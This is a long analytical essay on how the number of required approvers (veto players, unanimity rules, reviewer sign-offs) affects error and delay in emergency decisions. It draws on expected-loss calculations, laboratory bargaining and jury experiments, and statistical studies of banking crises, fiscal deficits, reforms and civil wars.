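According to *The Rule of Unanimity*, failing to act jointly also leaves an external cost in place. A veto therefore protects people from bad collective decisions but not from the harm of inaction, such as failing to build a flood wall. *The Costs of Decision-Making* treats decision costs as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity, but reviewers' mistakes are another. People sometimes refuse a measure that they would want if they judged it correctly, so a unanimity rule can do harm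 even if voting is free and instant.

### The best number of reviewers

Errors and delay can go into a single sum. Take a hierarchy of n independent reviewers who work one after another, with the same probabilities as before (0.7, 0.95 and 0.30). Each review adds a delay that costs d. The expected loss is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) × I + 0.3 × 0.30ⁿ × A + 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ × n × d.

The three terms are wrongful inaction, wrongful action and delay. The delay term covers only warranted actions that go ahead, because a blocked warranted action already incurs the full loss I and delaying an unwarranted action does no harm. Sah and Stiglitz similarly suggest counting delay only for accepted projects, though they include the bad ones. If either error means a loss of 100 and each review adds a delay loss of 3, the total loss with two reviewers is 6.8 + 2.7 + 3.8 = 13.3.

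| Reviewers who must all approve | Both errors cost 100, each review costs 3 | Each review costs 15 instead | Wrongful action costs 1,000 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (act at once) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 300.0 |
| 1 | 14.5 | **22.5** | 95.5 |
| 2 | **13.3** | 28.5 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 37.8 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 47.4 | **22.3** |
| 5 | 24.0 | 56.5 | 24.7 |

In the first case, two reviewers are best. A third would reduce losses from wrongful action by 1.9 but increase losses from wrongful inaction by 3.2, so adding one would do harm even if the review took no time. In the second case, delay makes a second reviewer not worthwhile, because the extra review would reduce losses from errors by 3 but add 9 in losses from delay. If each type of error causes a loss of 100, one reviewer becomes better than two when the delay from each review causes a loss of about 5, and acting without any review becomes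 best when that loss exceeds about 26. In the last case, wrongful action is so harmful that four reviewers are worth the delay.

The best number of reviewers also depends heavily on how often the alarm is genuine. If action were warranted in only one case in twenty, with the losses as in the first column, five reviewers would be best. Air defence crews who see many false alarms therefore need more checks than paramedics, whose callers are usually ill, even if both groups are equally good at their jobs.

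A quorum does better than any number in the first column. The loss is 4.6 if five reviewers work at the same time, approval from any four is enough, and the round takes as long as one review. Even if an official consults all five in turn, the loss is 12.8.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All these results assume that reviewers judge independently. In the first column of the table, a second sign-off stops being worthwhile if the second reviewer simply follows the first in more than 37% of cases. If the second reviewer always follows, the loss is 16.5, compared with 14.5 for one reviewer. The danger is greater where wrongful action causes a loss of 1,000. An organisation that collects four signatures may expect a loss of 22.3, and probably believes it is much safer than with one reviewer. But if the last three signatories just follow the first, the loss is 101.5, which is slightly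 worse than with one reviewer.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they may read the same intelligence summary or rely on the same sensor. If one in ten unwarranted alarms rests on evidence that would fool anyone, adding reviewers who see only that evidence cannot bring wrongful approvals below 10% of unwarranted alarms. Adding a second sensor might prevent more of these errors than adding another reviewer.

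Deference may also be reasonable. A third reviewer might doubt an action but see that two colleagues have independently approved it. On the figures above, the probability that the action is warranted is 0.63, so the third reviewer should sign if wrongly approving and wrongly blocking an action are equally bad. A reviewer who reasons this way will always sign after two approvals, so the third review only adds delay.

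If ten signatories have agreed every time for years, they are probably either following each other or approving nearly everything. Ten independent reviewers who each pass 95% of warranted actions would produce at least one refusal in 40% of warranted cases. *When Consensus Acquits* extends this idea to courts in which someone may have captured the judges. Captured judges are hardest to tell from independent ones when all vote to convict, so the best rule may be to acquit when the vote for guilt is unanimous and convict only if somebody dissents. The paper gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example.

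### Reviewers who allow for each other's votes

Reviewers may defer to each other even when they vote in secret. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a unanimity rule can make juries more likely to convict innocent people. If conviction requires all twelve votes, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven have voted to convict. A juror who wants the right verdict should therefore choose a vote as if the other eleven have done so. Eleven votes to convict look like strong evidence of guilt and may outweigh the juror's own doubts, in which case the juror votes to convict. But the other eleven may have reasoned the same way, which would make their votes weaker evidence than they appear.

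The argument carries over to reviewers who must all approve an action. Those who think the action warranted approve it, and those with doubts approve it anyway with some probability s. In equilibrium, doubtful reviewers are indifferent between approving and refusing, given that everyone else has approved. With the example's figures and equal costs for both errors, this requires

0.7 × 0.05 × (0.95 + 0.05s)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3 × 0.70 × (0.30 + 0.70s)ⁿ⁻¹.

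The left side is the expected loss from refusing and the right side is the expected loss from approving, each divided by 100. With two reviewers, a reviewer with doubts always does better by refusing, so s is zero. For larger groups, the equation gives the following results.

| Reviewers | s | Unwarranted actions approved, honest votes | Same, strategic votes | Warranted actions blocked, honest votes | Same, strategic votes |
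|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 2.7% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.2% | 9.3% | 22.6% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 0.77 | below 0.001% | 12.3% | 46.0% | 12.9% |

When reviewers vote honestly, wrongful action becomes very rare as the group grows, but when they vote strategically, each reviewer after the third makes it more likely. Strategic voting is still a sensible response to a bad rule, because it blocks far fewer warranted actions and, in a large group, leads to lower total losses than honest voting. If any four of five could approve an action, reviewers would have no reason to hide their doubts, and the rates of wrongful action and wrongful blocking would each fall to about 2 or 3%.

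In the case where two reviewers were the best number, strategic approval begins with the third, and this is not a coincidence. Leaving delay aside, a third reviewer is worth having only if one refusal should outweigh two approvals. If it should, a doubtful reviewer has no reason to approve. When the loss from wrongful action is 1,000, reviewers vote honestly in groups of up to four, which was also the best number in that case. An organisation that adds sign-offs beyond the best number therefore gives its reviewers a reason to stop reporting what they think.

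*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) disputes the conclusion for real juries, in which members can talk to each other and a split vote may lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. The paper identifies general conditions under which jurors vote honestly if either feature is present, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Officials could copy these features by holding a call before they vote and by sending a disputed request back for another look instead of rejecting it. Either step would take time, which an emergency may not allow. Feddersen also told Chen, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that he doubted unanimity encourages much discussion.

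### Shared responsibility

The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson once found that promising companies were not winning enough votes on its investment committee, so it changed the rule to require only one yes vote. The partners then became much less inclined to vote yes, and the change did not have the intended effect. Piezunka and Schilke use this story to introduce their experiments in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, where people also approved more readily when more approvals were required. An extra sign-off may therefore block less than the formulas suggest, because each reviewer becomes a little less strict. In the mutual funds Csaszar studied, though, this evidently did not cancel the effect of a higher threshold.

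Piezunka and Schilke explain the change through what voters infer from each other's votes, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer do. Reviewers may also put in less work when others review the same action. A sole reviewer prevents every unwarranted action they spot, but a catch by one of five reviewers makes a difference only if the other four miss the action. If each passes 30% of unwarranted actions, that happens in 0.30⁴, or 0.8%, of cases. If a careful reading takes an evening, each reviewer has little reason to do one. Two careless reviewers who each pass 55% of unwarranted actions together stop only about as many as one careful reviewer who passes 30%, and they take longer. The same is true of four reviewers who each pass 74%.

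Sah and Stiglitz noticed that more important decisions usually need approval from more people, so each approver matters less. They thought this might explain why even people in high positions often feel powerless. An organisation can partly avoid the problem by giving each reviewer a separate question, so that one checks the instrument, for example, and another checks the legal authority. Reviewers then can't assume that a colleague has done their work, but they also don't catch each other's mistakes.

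## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and majority rule

The formulas for delay and error use a fixed probability that an approver agrees, but people may vote differently when the rule changes. Someone whose consent is required might refuse in order to get better terms, or might agree to avoid blocking the plan. Real cabinets and agencies differ in too many ways to show which happens more often, so economists have run experiments with paid volunteers, mostly students, changing only the number of votes a decision needs.

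### The Baron-Ferejohn game

Most of the experiments on delay use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A group has a sum of money to divide. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and everyone votes. If enough members accept, the group divides the money as proposed and the game ends. If not, the sum shrinks by a known amount and a new round begins with another randomly chosen proposer.

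Suppose there are three players and the sum shrinks by 10% after each failed proposal. A player who turns down an offer can expect, on average, a third of the remaining 90%, which is 30% of the original sum. An offer of 30% should therefore be just enough to buy a vote. Under majority rule the proposer needs one other vote and should offer 30% to one player, nothing to the other, and keep 70%. Under unanimity the proposer needs both other votes and should offer each player 30% and keep 40%. Under either rule, the first proposal should pass.

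The theory predicts no delay under either rule because, as Häge argued, players who know what everyone wants can settle at once. If groups in the laboratory do take longer under one rule, the cause must be how people respond to that rule.

### Holding out for a better offer

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, ran this game with 48 Oxford students in groups of three. Each group had £20 to divide, and the sum shrank by 10% per round. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, each playing 15 times with changing partners. First-round proposals failed 13% of the time under majority rule and 30% under unanimity.

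Part of that gap arose because three people had to agree instead of two. Having a veto also made individuals less willing to accept poor offers, as Miller and Vanberg found by comparing votes on similar offers. When an offer was only just sufficient in theory, players refused it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. They accepted about 90% of offers above 31% of the sum under either rule.

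Miller and Vanberg suggest that the difference comes from the fear of exclusion. Under majority rule, a player who refuses an offer may get nothing next time, and in the last ten games more than three quarters of proposals left one player with nothing. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so refusing seems to carry little risk. In the 22 cases they could follow, players who refused gained less than one percentage point on average. The refused offers averaged 28% and the next offers 32%, but the sum had shrunk by a tenth, so the next offers were worth 28.8% of the original.

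The veto protected people from the external costs that worried Buchanan and Tullock, because almost every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30%. A single veto holder can also slow a group down. Miller and Vanberg report that when John Kagel and colleagues let one member of a three-person group block whatever the majority passed, that player got a larger share and agreement took longer.

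### Larger groups

Buchanan and Tullock expected the extra time and effort needed for unanimity to grow with the size of the group. Miller and Vanberg (2014) tested this in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, with 101 students in groups of three or seven. Delay was much more expensive this time because the sum to be divided halved after every failed round.

| | Three players | Seven players |
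|---|---|---|
| First proposals that failed, majority rule | 12% | 25% |
| First proposals that failed, unanimity | 26% | 33% |
| Other members' votes in favour, majority rule | 67% | 59% |
| Other members' votes in favour, unanimity | 84% | 91% |

Larger groups and unanimity both led to more failures, but unanimity did not have a larger effect in larger groups. It raised the failure rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three and by 8 in groups of seven. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only two sessions for each combination of rule and group size. The unanimity effect itself also becomes less certain once the analysis allows for similar behaviour within a session.

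In groups of seven under unanimity, players who were offered less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% in the other three conditions. More proposals still failed in these groups because six other people had to accept and because proposers asked for more. Proposers claimed 1.28 times an equal share on average, compared with 1.07 times in groups of three.

These figures also test the multiplication that Pressman and Wildavsky applied to Oakland. If six people each accept with probability 0.91 and decide independently, all six accept 57% of the time. The actual pass rate was 67%, because people tended to refuse the same bad proposals. If later rounds failed as often as the first, a group of seven would need about 1.5 rounds on average under unanimity and 1.3 under majority rule. The difference is small, but each extra round in this game destroyed half of what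 was left.

### Talking while the risk grows

Players in these two experiments could communicate only through proposals and votes. Miller and Vanberg expected that letting them state demands beforehand would add more delay under unanimity. But in 2019 Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman found that talk can make delays less frequent, presumably because players learn what the others will accept. Their players lost nothing by talking, which is seldom true in an emergency.

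In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, Merkel and Vanberg (2020) let players talk before the proposer made an offer, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without one. If it did, each player received a fixed payment, and these payments added up to less than the amount being divided. Unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns than majority rule when the payments differed between players, but not when they were equal.

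One explanation is that an equal split is the obvious agreement when players are in the same position. If one of them would lose little in a breakdown, that player can argue for more while the others insist on equality. In the war of attrition, too, the delay disappears when the burden is shared equally. If this carries over to real emergencies, requiring everyone's consent should cause the longest delays when the danger is uneven, for example when a flooded district and a dry one must both approve the use of a common reserve.

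Often the parties also do not know how badly the others need a deal. In the game that Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) study in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, a proposer has two rounds to buy votes from two responders, and bargaining may break down between rounds. Only the responders know what they would receive in a breakdown. The theory predicts that responders will demand more for their votes in the first round if the proposer needs both votes than if one is enough. This is probably because refusing an offer suggests that a responder would do well in a breakdown, and a proposer who needs both votes then has to offer more, while one who needs a single vote can turn to the other responder.

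### When waiting is the right decision

In the standard game, the sum can only shrink, so any delay is a mistake. In real emergencies, waiting sometimes helps, because a second reading may show that the alarm was false or a better remedy may arrive. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) reports an experiment in which the sum could also grow. Groups of three students in San Diego started with $24. If they did not agree, there was a 20% chance that the game would end with nothing for anyone. Otherwise, the next round was equally likely to bring $24 or a larger sum, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others.

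When the larger sum is $48, the group does better by waiting. Let V be the expected value of entering a new round for a group that always holds out for $48. In each round, the group has a 50% chance of getting $48. Otherwise it waits again, with an 80% chance of reaching another round. So V = 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 0.8 × V, which gives V = 40. Waiting in the first round is therefore worth 0.8 × 40, or $32, compared with the $24 on offer.

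Each player's share of the $32 is $10.67. Under unanimity, all three must get at least that much to settle early, and $24 is not enough. Under majority rule, two players need only $21.33 between them, so they can gain by taking the $24 and leaving the third with nothing, even though the group as a whole loses. With $96 as the larger sum, waiting is worth $64, and even two players would need $42.67 to settle early, so majority rule should also lead to waiting.

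| Rule and larger sum | Small sum postponed, theory | Small sum postponed, observed | Proposals to divide the small sum that voters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, $48 | 0% | 54% | 7% |
| Unanimity, $48 | 100% | 80% | 58% |
| Majority, $96 | 100% | 73% | 15% |
| Unanimity, $96 | 100% | 95% | 68% |

Groups waited more under unanimity than under majority rule in both the $48 and the $96 sessions, although the theory predicts a difference only in the $48 sessions. Majority groups fit the theory less well. In the $48 sessions they waited far more than predicted, probably because they shared more equally than the theory assumes. All three members received something in 61% of the agreements over the larger sum, so being left out was less of a threat. In the $96 sessions majority groups waited less than predicted. Agranov and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which discourages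 waiting most when a player might be left out later.

The veto let voters stop hasty proposers. Under unanimity, a single vote decided 47% of the rejections of proposals to divide the small sum in the $48 sessions and 74% in the $96 sessions. The voters were not simply asking for a bigger share, since in the $96 sessions they accepted only 35% of equal three-way splits of the $24 under unanimity, compared with 97% under majority rule. In separate sessions where the sum always stayed at $24, voters accepted nearly all equal splits under both rules.

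Waiting was still risky, and it clearly raised average earnings only when the prize was large. The published shares imply that about 30% of unanimity games with the $48 prize ended with nothing, compared with about 15% under majority rule, while average earnings were almost the same, at $26 or $27 per game. With the $96 prize, unanimity groups earned an average of about $56 per game and majority groups about $47.

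Unanimity groups were also reasonably good at recognizing when to stop waiting. Once the larger sum was available, they rarely postponed, and not significantly more often than majority groups. However, when the sum stayed at $24 and they could gain nothing by waiting, they rejected 26% of proposals, while majority groups rejected 8%.

### Accuracy with and without discussion

In all these games, players know the facts and disagree about the money. Jury experiments are closer to two officials checking a river gauge, because the participants all want the right answer but are unsure what it is.

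Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that a unanimity rule leads voters who doubt a defendant's guilt to vote to convict anyway. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars they had been given. Each member privately drew a ball whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. Choosing one of the jars, the equivalent of convicting, required either a majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the rule being tested. Under unanimity, when members voted without consulting each other, those whose ball indicated innocence voted to convict between a third and a half of the time. The predicted rates were 31% in groups of three and 65% in groups of six.

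Individuals therefore behaved roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected, but groups did not, because unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. One reason may be that a wrongful conviction under unanimity needs every vote, so such convictions quickly become rarer if doubtful members vote to convict less often than predicted. For a group of six, the theory predicts that doubtful members vote to convict 65% of the time and that 19% of innocent defendants are convicted. If doubtful members instead vote to convict 50% of the time, 8% of innocent defendants are convicted, but the share of guilty defendants who go free rises from 48% to 62%. In an emergency, this would mean fewer rash steps and more failures to act, as the simpler model with honest reviewers also implies.

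Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, in some groups whose members wanted the same outcome and in others whose interests conflicted. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different decisions, in line with theory. With free discussion, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. Members mostly sent their messages to the whole group and revealed what they had seen. People who have the same evidence and want the same outcome will usually agree, so it matters little whether the rule requires five votes or nine.

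A short call before the vote may therefore improve accuracy more than changing the number of required signatures. But when time is short, a group of five that needs three votes can stop talking once three members are convinced, while a group that needs all five has to continue. The two rules could then lead to different results again, as they did in Merkel and Vanberg's groups when members had unequal fallbacks.

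### Students and emergencies

These experiments can keep conditions other than the voting rule nearly the same. Miller and Vanberg's written instructions for the two rules were almost identical, so differences in culture, law or the severity of a crisis cannot explain why more proposals failed under unanimity. Statistical comparisons of real governments cannot rule out such differences so easily.

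The stakes were tiny, however. An Oxford student earned about £10, and a failed round in the first experiment reduced £20 to £18. People might hold out less if a delay could kill someone, or more if agreeing could end their careers. The players also faced no shared threat and had only to divide money. Officials approving a flood warning have little to divide, so these experiments probably overstate how often they would refuse in order to bargain. The experiments may be a better guide to disputes over who pays for a quarantine or accepts evacuated patients.

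The experiments also left out differences in expertise and rank. Each juror held a clue of the same known quality, whereas a hydrologist may understand a faulty gauge far better than the four officials who also have to sign. Players in the bargaining experiments sat at computer terminals and did not know who their partners were, so no one had to contradict a superior. In a ministry, junior staff may simply follow the minister, and a unanimity rule could then lose much of the protection against errors that it offers in the jury experiments.

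The experiments also leave out most of the delay that comes from waiting for replies, because everyone was in the same room and had to vote before the game could continue. Such waiting made up most of the delay in the Oakland calculation. Experiments of this kind can measure how a rule affects refusals, but not how long an absent approver takes to answer.

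## Statistical studies of financial crises, reforms and civil wars

Researchers studying real crises can observe what the experiments left out, such as absent approvers, high stakes and ministers who could bring down a government, but they cannot change one rule and hold everything else constant. Delay is also hard to observe, so most of the studies use a proxy, such as the cost of a bank rescue, the number of reforms in a year or the length of a war.

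### Banking crises

A bank is insolvent when its loans are worth less than what it owes depositors and other creditors. A government that learns of this can close the bank, replace its managers or force a merger. It can also leave the bank alone and relax the rules for it, which economists call *forbearance*. The bank's owners have little left to lose and tend to make riskier loans, so waiting usually makes the final loss larger.

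Keefer (2001), in *Banking crises and the effect of political checks and balances*, compared 40 banking crises in 35 countries. He measured veto players with an index called Checks, which adds up the president or prime minister, the legislative chambers and the coalition parties, with some adjustments, and runs from one to seven in his sample. He looked at how much public money each government put into its financial sector and whether it practised forbearance for at least a year after learning of the insolvencies. Governments put in an average of 12.8% of GDP, and they practised forbearance for that long in 26 of the crises.

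Transfers and the chance of forbearance were both lower in countries with more checks. In a country with an average-sized financial sector, each additional check was associated with transfers about 2.7% of GDP lower. Keefer reports that the chance of forbearance was 5.5 percentage points lower, although the coefficients in his table imply about 8.5. Under the war-of-attrition model, more veto players should instead lead to more delay, larger losses and a more expensive rescue.

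Keefer's explanation is that veto players have to share the proceeds of favours. In his model, banks pay politicians for lenient treatment, and every veto player must agree to it and gets an equal part of the payment. Voters re-elect politicians who keep the favours below a certain limit. If the limit is too strict, the politicians do better by taking all they can at once and losing office. Suppose that they could collect at most 100 a year between them, that they discount the future at 10% a year, and that holding office is worth 2 a year more to each of them than a private career. The smallest yearly total that keeps n veto players from taking everything at once is

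(0.1 × 100 − 2n) / 1.1.

This is 7.3 for one veto player, 5.5 for two and zero for five. With more veto players, each gets less of the money but enjoys holding office just as much, so voters can insist on a stricter limit.

The explanation works only if favours require the consent of all veto players, as large transfers do in most governments. But a smaller transfer may then mean only that some veto players refused to spend the money, as ordinary veto player theory would predict. Forbearance may not require everyone's consent, because a government can grant it by doing nothing. Keefer notes that if a favour continues until all veto players agree to end it, a bank may need to win over only one of them, and the number of veto players would hardly matter. He adds that the executive alone often decides whether to intervene in a bank, so the index may count people who had no say.

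The forbearance result is also the weaker one statistically. Keefer calls it borderline significant, and because of how he set up the equation, the p-value of 0.02 for checks applies to a hypothetical country with no financial sector. When he controlled for changes in export and import prices, only 30 crises remained and the p-value rose to 0.10. An election one year closer went with a chance of forbearance about 18 percentage points lower, a larger effect than that of one more check. The effect of checks on transfers depends on the size of the financial sector. Keefer estimates that it disappears when the money supply reaches about 71% of GDP, and that above that level more checks go with larger transfers.

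### Thailand and Indonesia in 1997

Thailand's financial crisis shows how one member of a government can prolong forbearance. The governing coalition had at least six parties, and the prime minister risked losing his majority if he overruled any of them. On 3 March 1997, the finance minister and the central bank governor told the ten weakest finance companies to raise more capital within sixty days. According to *Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre, 2001), several senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies and blocked the plan, and the central bank had to lend the companies large sums to keep them from failing.

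In late June a new finance minister suspended 16 companies and gave them thirty days to arrange mergers. The second-largest party in the coalition stopped this too. By late July, emergency loans to the 16 had reached about a tenth of Thailand's GDP. The minister suspended another 42 companies in August, but in October he extended the restructuring deadline without setting a new date. The prime minister announced his resignation on 3 November, eight months after the first attempt to act.

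MacIntyre argues that having too few veto players is also dangerous for investors. A government with very few may suffer from *volatility*, swinging from one policy to another because nobody can hold it to its promises, while one with many may suffer from *rigidity*, being unable to make the changes it wants. The risk to investors should therefore be U-shaped, falling at first as veto players are added and then rising, as the total loss did in the earlier example of reviewers.

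| Country | Veto players, by MacIntyre's count | Policy during the crisis | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | at least 6 | rigid | severe |
| Philippines | 3 | slow on some measures but fairly consistent | mildest of the four |
| Malaysia | 1, a coalition dominated by one party | volatile | severe |
| Indonesia | 1, President Suharto | more volatile still | by far the worst |

Suharto dominated his party, which dominated the Indonesian parliament, so he could reverse any policy he had announced. Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti (2005) report in *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* that Indonesia's currency lost 80% of its value and its economy shrank by nearly 15%.

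On speed alone, these cases fit the prediction that more veto players mean more delay. The U-shape appears because investors also care whether a policy lasts. MacIntyre concedes that four cases cannot firmly establish his argument. Malaysia and Indonesia are also awkward for it because they fared very differently despite each having one veto player. He attributes this to Malaysia's veto player being a party leadership, which could restrain its leader, rather than a single man as in Indonesia.

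His account of the Philippines provides better evidence about the effect of approvals than the comparison between countries. The central bank could raise interest rates and tighten bank supervision under its own powers, and it did so steadily once the crisis began. President Fidel Ramos cut departmental spending, apart from staff costs, by 25% without asking Congress. But an income tax reform needed the consent of both chambers. The government repeatedly missed its target dates and had to extend an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan programme that should have ended in June. Congress agreed only on 8 December. The country, president and crisis were the same for every measure, so they cannot explain the difference in speed. Still, legislators facing an election had more reason to resist a tax reform than an interest-rate rise, so the extra approvals may not account for all of the delay.

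Hicken and colleagues tested the U-shape on 44 developing countries that had fixed or pegged exchange rates and had to devalue in the wave that followed Thailand's crisis. They measured recovery as average annual growth in 1997–2002 minus that in 1990–97. To measure veto players, they tried both Checks and PolconIII, another widely used index of political constraints. The table gives the change in annual growth their estimates imply for a devaluation that doubles the local price of a dollar.

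| Index | Few constraints | Intermediate | Many constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolconIII (values 0, 0.3 and 0.6) | about −10 points | about 0 | about −10 points |
| Checks (values 1, 3 and 5) | about 0 | about −7 points | about −1 point |

The results for PolconIII strongly support MacIntyre. Those for Checks suggest that an intermediate number of veto players is worst, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a linear relationship. Scholars use both indices to measure obstacles to policy change, so the choice of index can determine the conclusion. Hicken and colleagues found that recovery depended more reliably on the size of the group a leader needed to please to stay in office, but this result was no longer significant when they controlled for Checks.

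### Deficits after a fiscal crisis

Alesina and colleagues found that governments facing fewer constraints respond more strongly to a crisis. They used more than 2,600 annual observations from 1960 to 2003 and classed a year as a fiscal crisis if the budget deficit was above 4.75% of GDP, which put it in the top quarter of their data. They measured constraints on the executive on a scale from 1 to 7 and looked at how the deficit changed over the next one to four years.

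Their estimates imply the following differences, in percentage points of GDP.

| | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cut associated with the crisis, fewest constraints | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Cut associated with the crisis, most constraints | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Total gap between the two governments | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The constrained governments' response seems to be weak as well as late. In the first two rows, the most constrained governments appear to delay and then catch up, making a little over a third of the other governments' cut in the first year and about three quarters of it by the fourth. But the estimates show that over longer periods deficits grow more under constrained governments whether or not there is a crisis. The last row includes this general tendency and shows the gap widening.

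There are several reasons for caution. The scale measures how constrained an executive is and does not count veto players. These constraints made no significant difference to how governments responded to high inflation. Alesina and colleagues say their paper has many problems of reverse causality. Their definition counts about a quarter of all years as crises, so many of these are probably chronic deficits and not emergencies. An unusually high deficit also tends to fall the next year even if nobody acts. If deficits fluctuate more under less constrained governments, this may explain some of those governments' apparent speed.

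These results seem to contradict Keefer's, but the two sets of findings are more consistent once we consider what happens without agreement. A deficit continues if nobody agrees to close it, and more constraints are associated with smaller cuts. A government transfers nothing to its banks unless the veto players agree, and more checks are associated with smaller transfers. In both cases, extra vetoes favour the outcome that needs no agreement. Only the forbearance result contradicts this pattern, and it is the least certain of the three.

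### Reforms in recessions

A crisis may also make governments more willing to act. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 countries over about twenty years from the mid-1980s. Research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports and recorded each concrete change separately, even when a government introduced several as a package. A typical government introduced about 18 measures a year.

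Governments introduced about 26% more reform measures in years when the economy shrank. They also introduced more when their left-right position was further from that of their recent predecessors. Both results fit the idea that governments act more when they are further from the outcome they want. Following Tsebelis, Angelova and colleagues measured the distance between the most left-wing and most right-wing parties in government, because parties between them add no further constraint on policy change. Across all governments, this distance had no significant effect on the number of reforms, contrary to the main prediction of veto player theory.

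The distance between the governing parties did have an effect in *minimal winning* cabinets, which lose their majority if any party leaves. As that distance rose from its lowest to its highest value, the predicted number of measures fell from about 21 a year to 14. In other coalitions, the governing parties may not be the ones with effective vetoes. A cabinet with more parties than it needs can pass a law without one of them, and a minority government needs votes from the opposition. The theory therefore did better where the researchers' count of vetoes was more likely to be right.

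For emergencies, the main weakness is that a yearly count measures how much governments did, not how quickly. A cabinet that passes 20 measures in December scores the same as one that passes them in January. The study also did not test whether a recession reduces the effect of distance between the parties, so the published results are consistent with a crisis either bringing divided cabinets up to the speed of united ones or leaving the gap unchanged. Recessions occurred in only about 8% of the 291 country-years.

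### Timing the decisions

Däubler (2008), in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, counted the days from a bill's introduction in parliament until it became law. He studied 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and similar entitlements in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. All of them came from the cabinet or from members of parliament in the governing parties.

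Bills from members of parliament took longer and were less likely to pass when the government had more parties or those parties were further apart. A second chamber slowed these bills only if the opposition controlled it and its consent was compulsory. Either condition alone made no significant difference. This supports the distinction between formal and effective vetoes, because a formal right to refuse mattered only when its holder had a reason to use it.

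For cabinet bills, none of these factors had any effect, probably because the delay came before the bills reached parliament. Ministers usually settle disputes with their coalition partners, and sound out the opposition if they need its votes, before they introduce a bill. If they spend nine months agreeing on a bill that parliament then passes in six weeks, the data include only the six weeks. About 96% of cabinet bills became law, compared with 25% of bills from the governing parties' members, which suggests that cabinets rarely introduced a bill before they had enough support.

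The same problem affects any study that starts timing at the formal proposal, including Schulz and Koenig's work on EU legislation. It is probably worse in a crisis, because a government that fears looking divided has more reason to keep its disagreements private. A researcher may see a week of silence followed by a unanimous decision. Däubler did not choose bills for their urgency, so they cannot show whether ministers settle such disputes faster when they have to.

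### Civil wars

The clearest link between veto players and duration comes from research on civil wars. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham, 2006) argues that wars last longer when more parties must approve a settlement. With more parties, fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, and it is harder for each party to judge the others' strength and intentions. Alliances also shift during the talks, and each party has a reason to hold out for better terms.

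*Testing the effect of veto players on duration*, a chapter in Cunningham's later book, counts a party as a veto player if it has its own aims, a cohesive organisation and enough military strength to continue the war alone. This definition comes close to an effective veto and does not depend on a group's place in a constitution or its number of seats at the negotiating table.

The book *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* covers more than 200 wars since World War II. Cunningham reports in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2011) that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. A typical war with four veto players does not necessarily last four times as long. For example, if 10% of wars with two veto players and 40% of wars with four lasted thirteen years, and the chance of peace in each group stayed the same every month,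 half of the wars with two would end within about four years and half of the wars with four within about ten.

*Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) examined the goals of all outside interventions in civil wars since World War II. States that intervened with their own agenda made wars substantially longer. This effect was much larger than that of interventions in general, which suggests that an extra participant causes the most delay when it wants something the existing parties cannot easily give it. This fits Tsebelis's absorption rule.

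Long wars may themselves explain part of the link, because they give rebel groups more time to split and new ones more time to form. Cunningham partly addresses this by using monthly data to compare the number of veto players at a given time with how long the war continues afterwards. The data cannot rule out that another factor, such as weak government control over remote areas, both attracts many armed groups to some conflicts and makes those conflicts harder to settle.

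Cunningham also compares Rwanda, where two sides began talks early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where many groups negotiated for a decade. But the Rwandan agreement did not prevent the genocide of 1994, so a quick agreement among few parties does not guarantee a good outcome.

The comparison with sign-offs also has limits. A government can abolish a sign-off or replace it with a quorum, but mediators cannot remove a rebel group's veto by leaving the group out of the talks, because it can keep fighting. The same may be true when one party to a crisis physically controls something the others need. In most administrative emergencies, though, an approver's power comes from a rule that someone has the authority to change.

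### Who had to sign?

Apart from the work on civil wars, most of these studies count constitutional or party actors and assume, often wrongly, that these were the actors who had to approve the measure in question.

| Study | What the researchers counted or measured | Who could hold up the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Keefer | executive, legislative chambers and coalition parties | for forbearance, often only the executive |
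| MacIntyre | legislative chambers, presidents and governing parties | in the Philippines, the central bank for interest rates and Congress for taxes |
| Alesina and colleagues | constraints on the executive, on a seven-point scale | whoever had to approve each tax rise or spending cut |
| Angelova and colleagues | distance between the governing parties | parties whose votes the government needed, including some in opposition |
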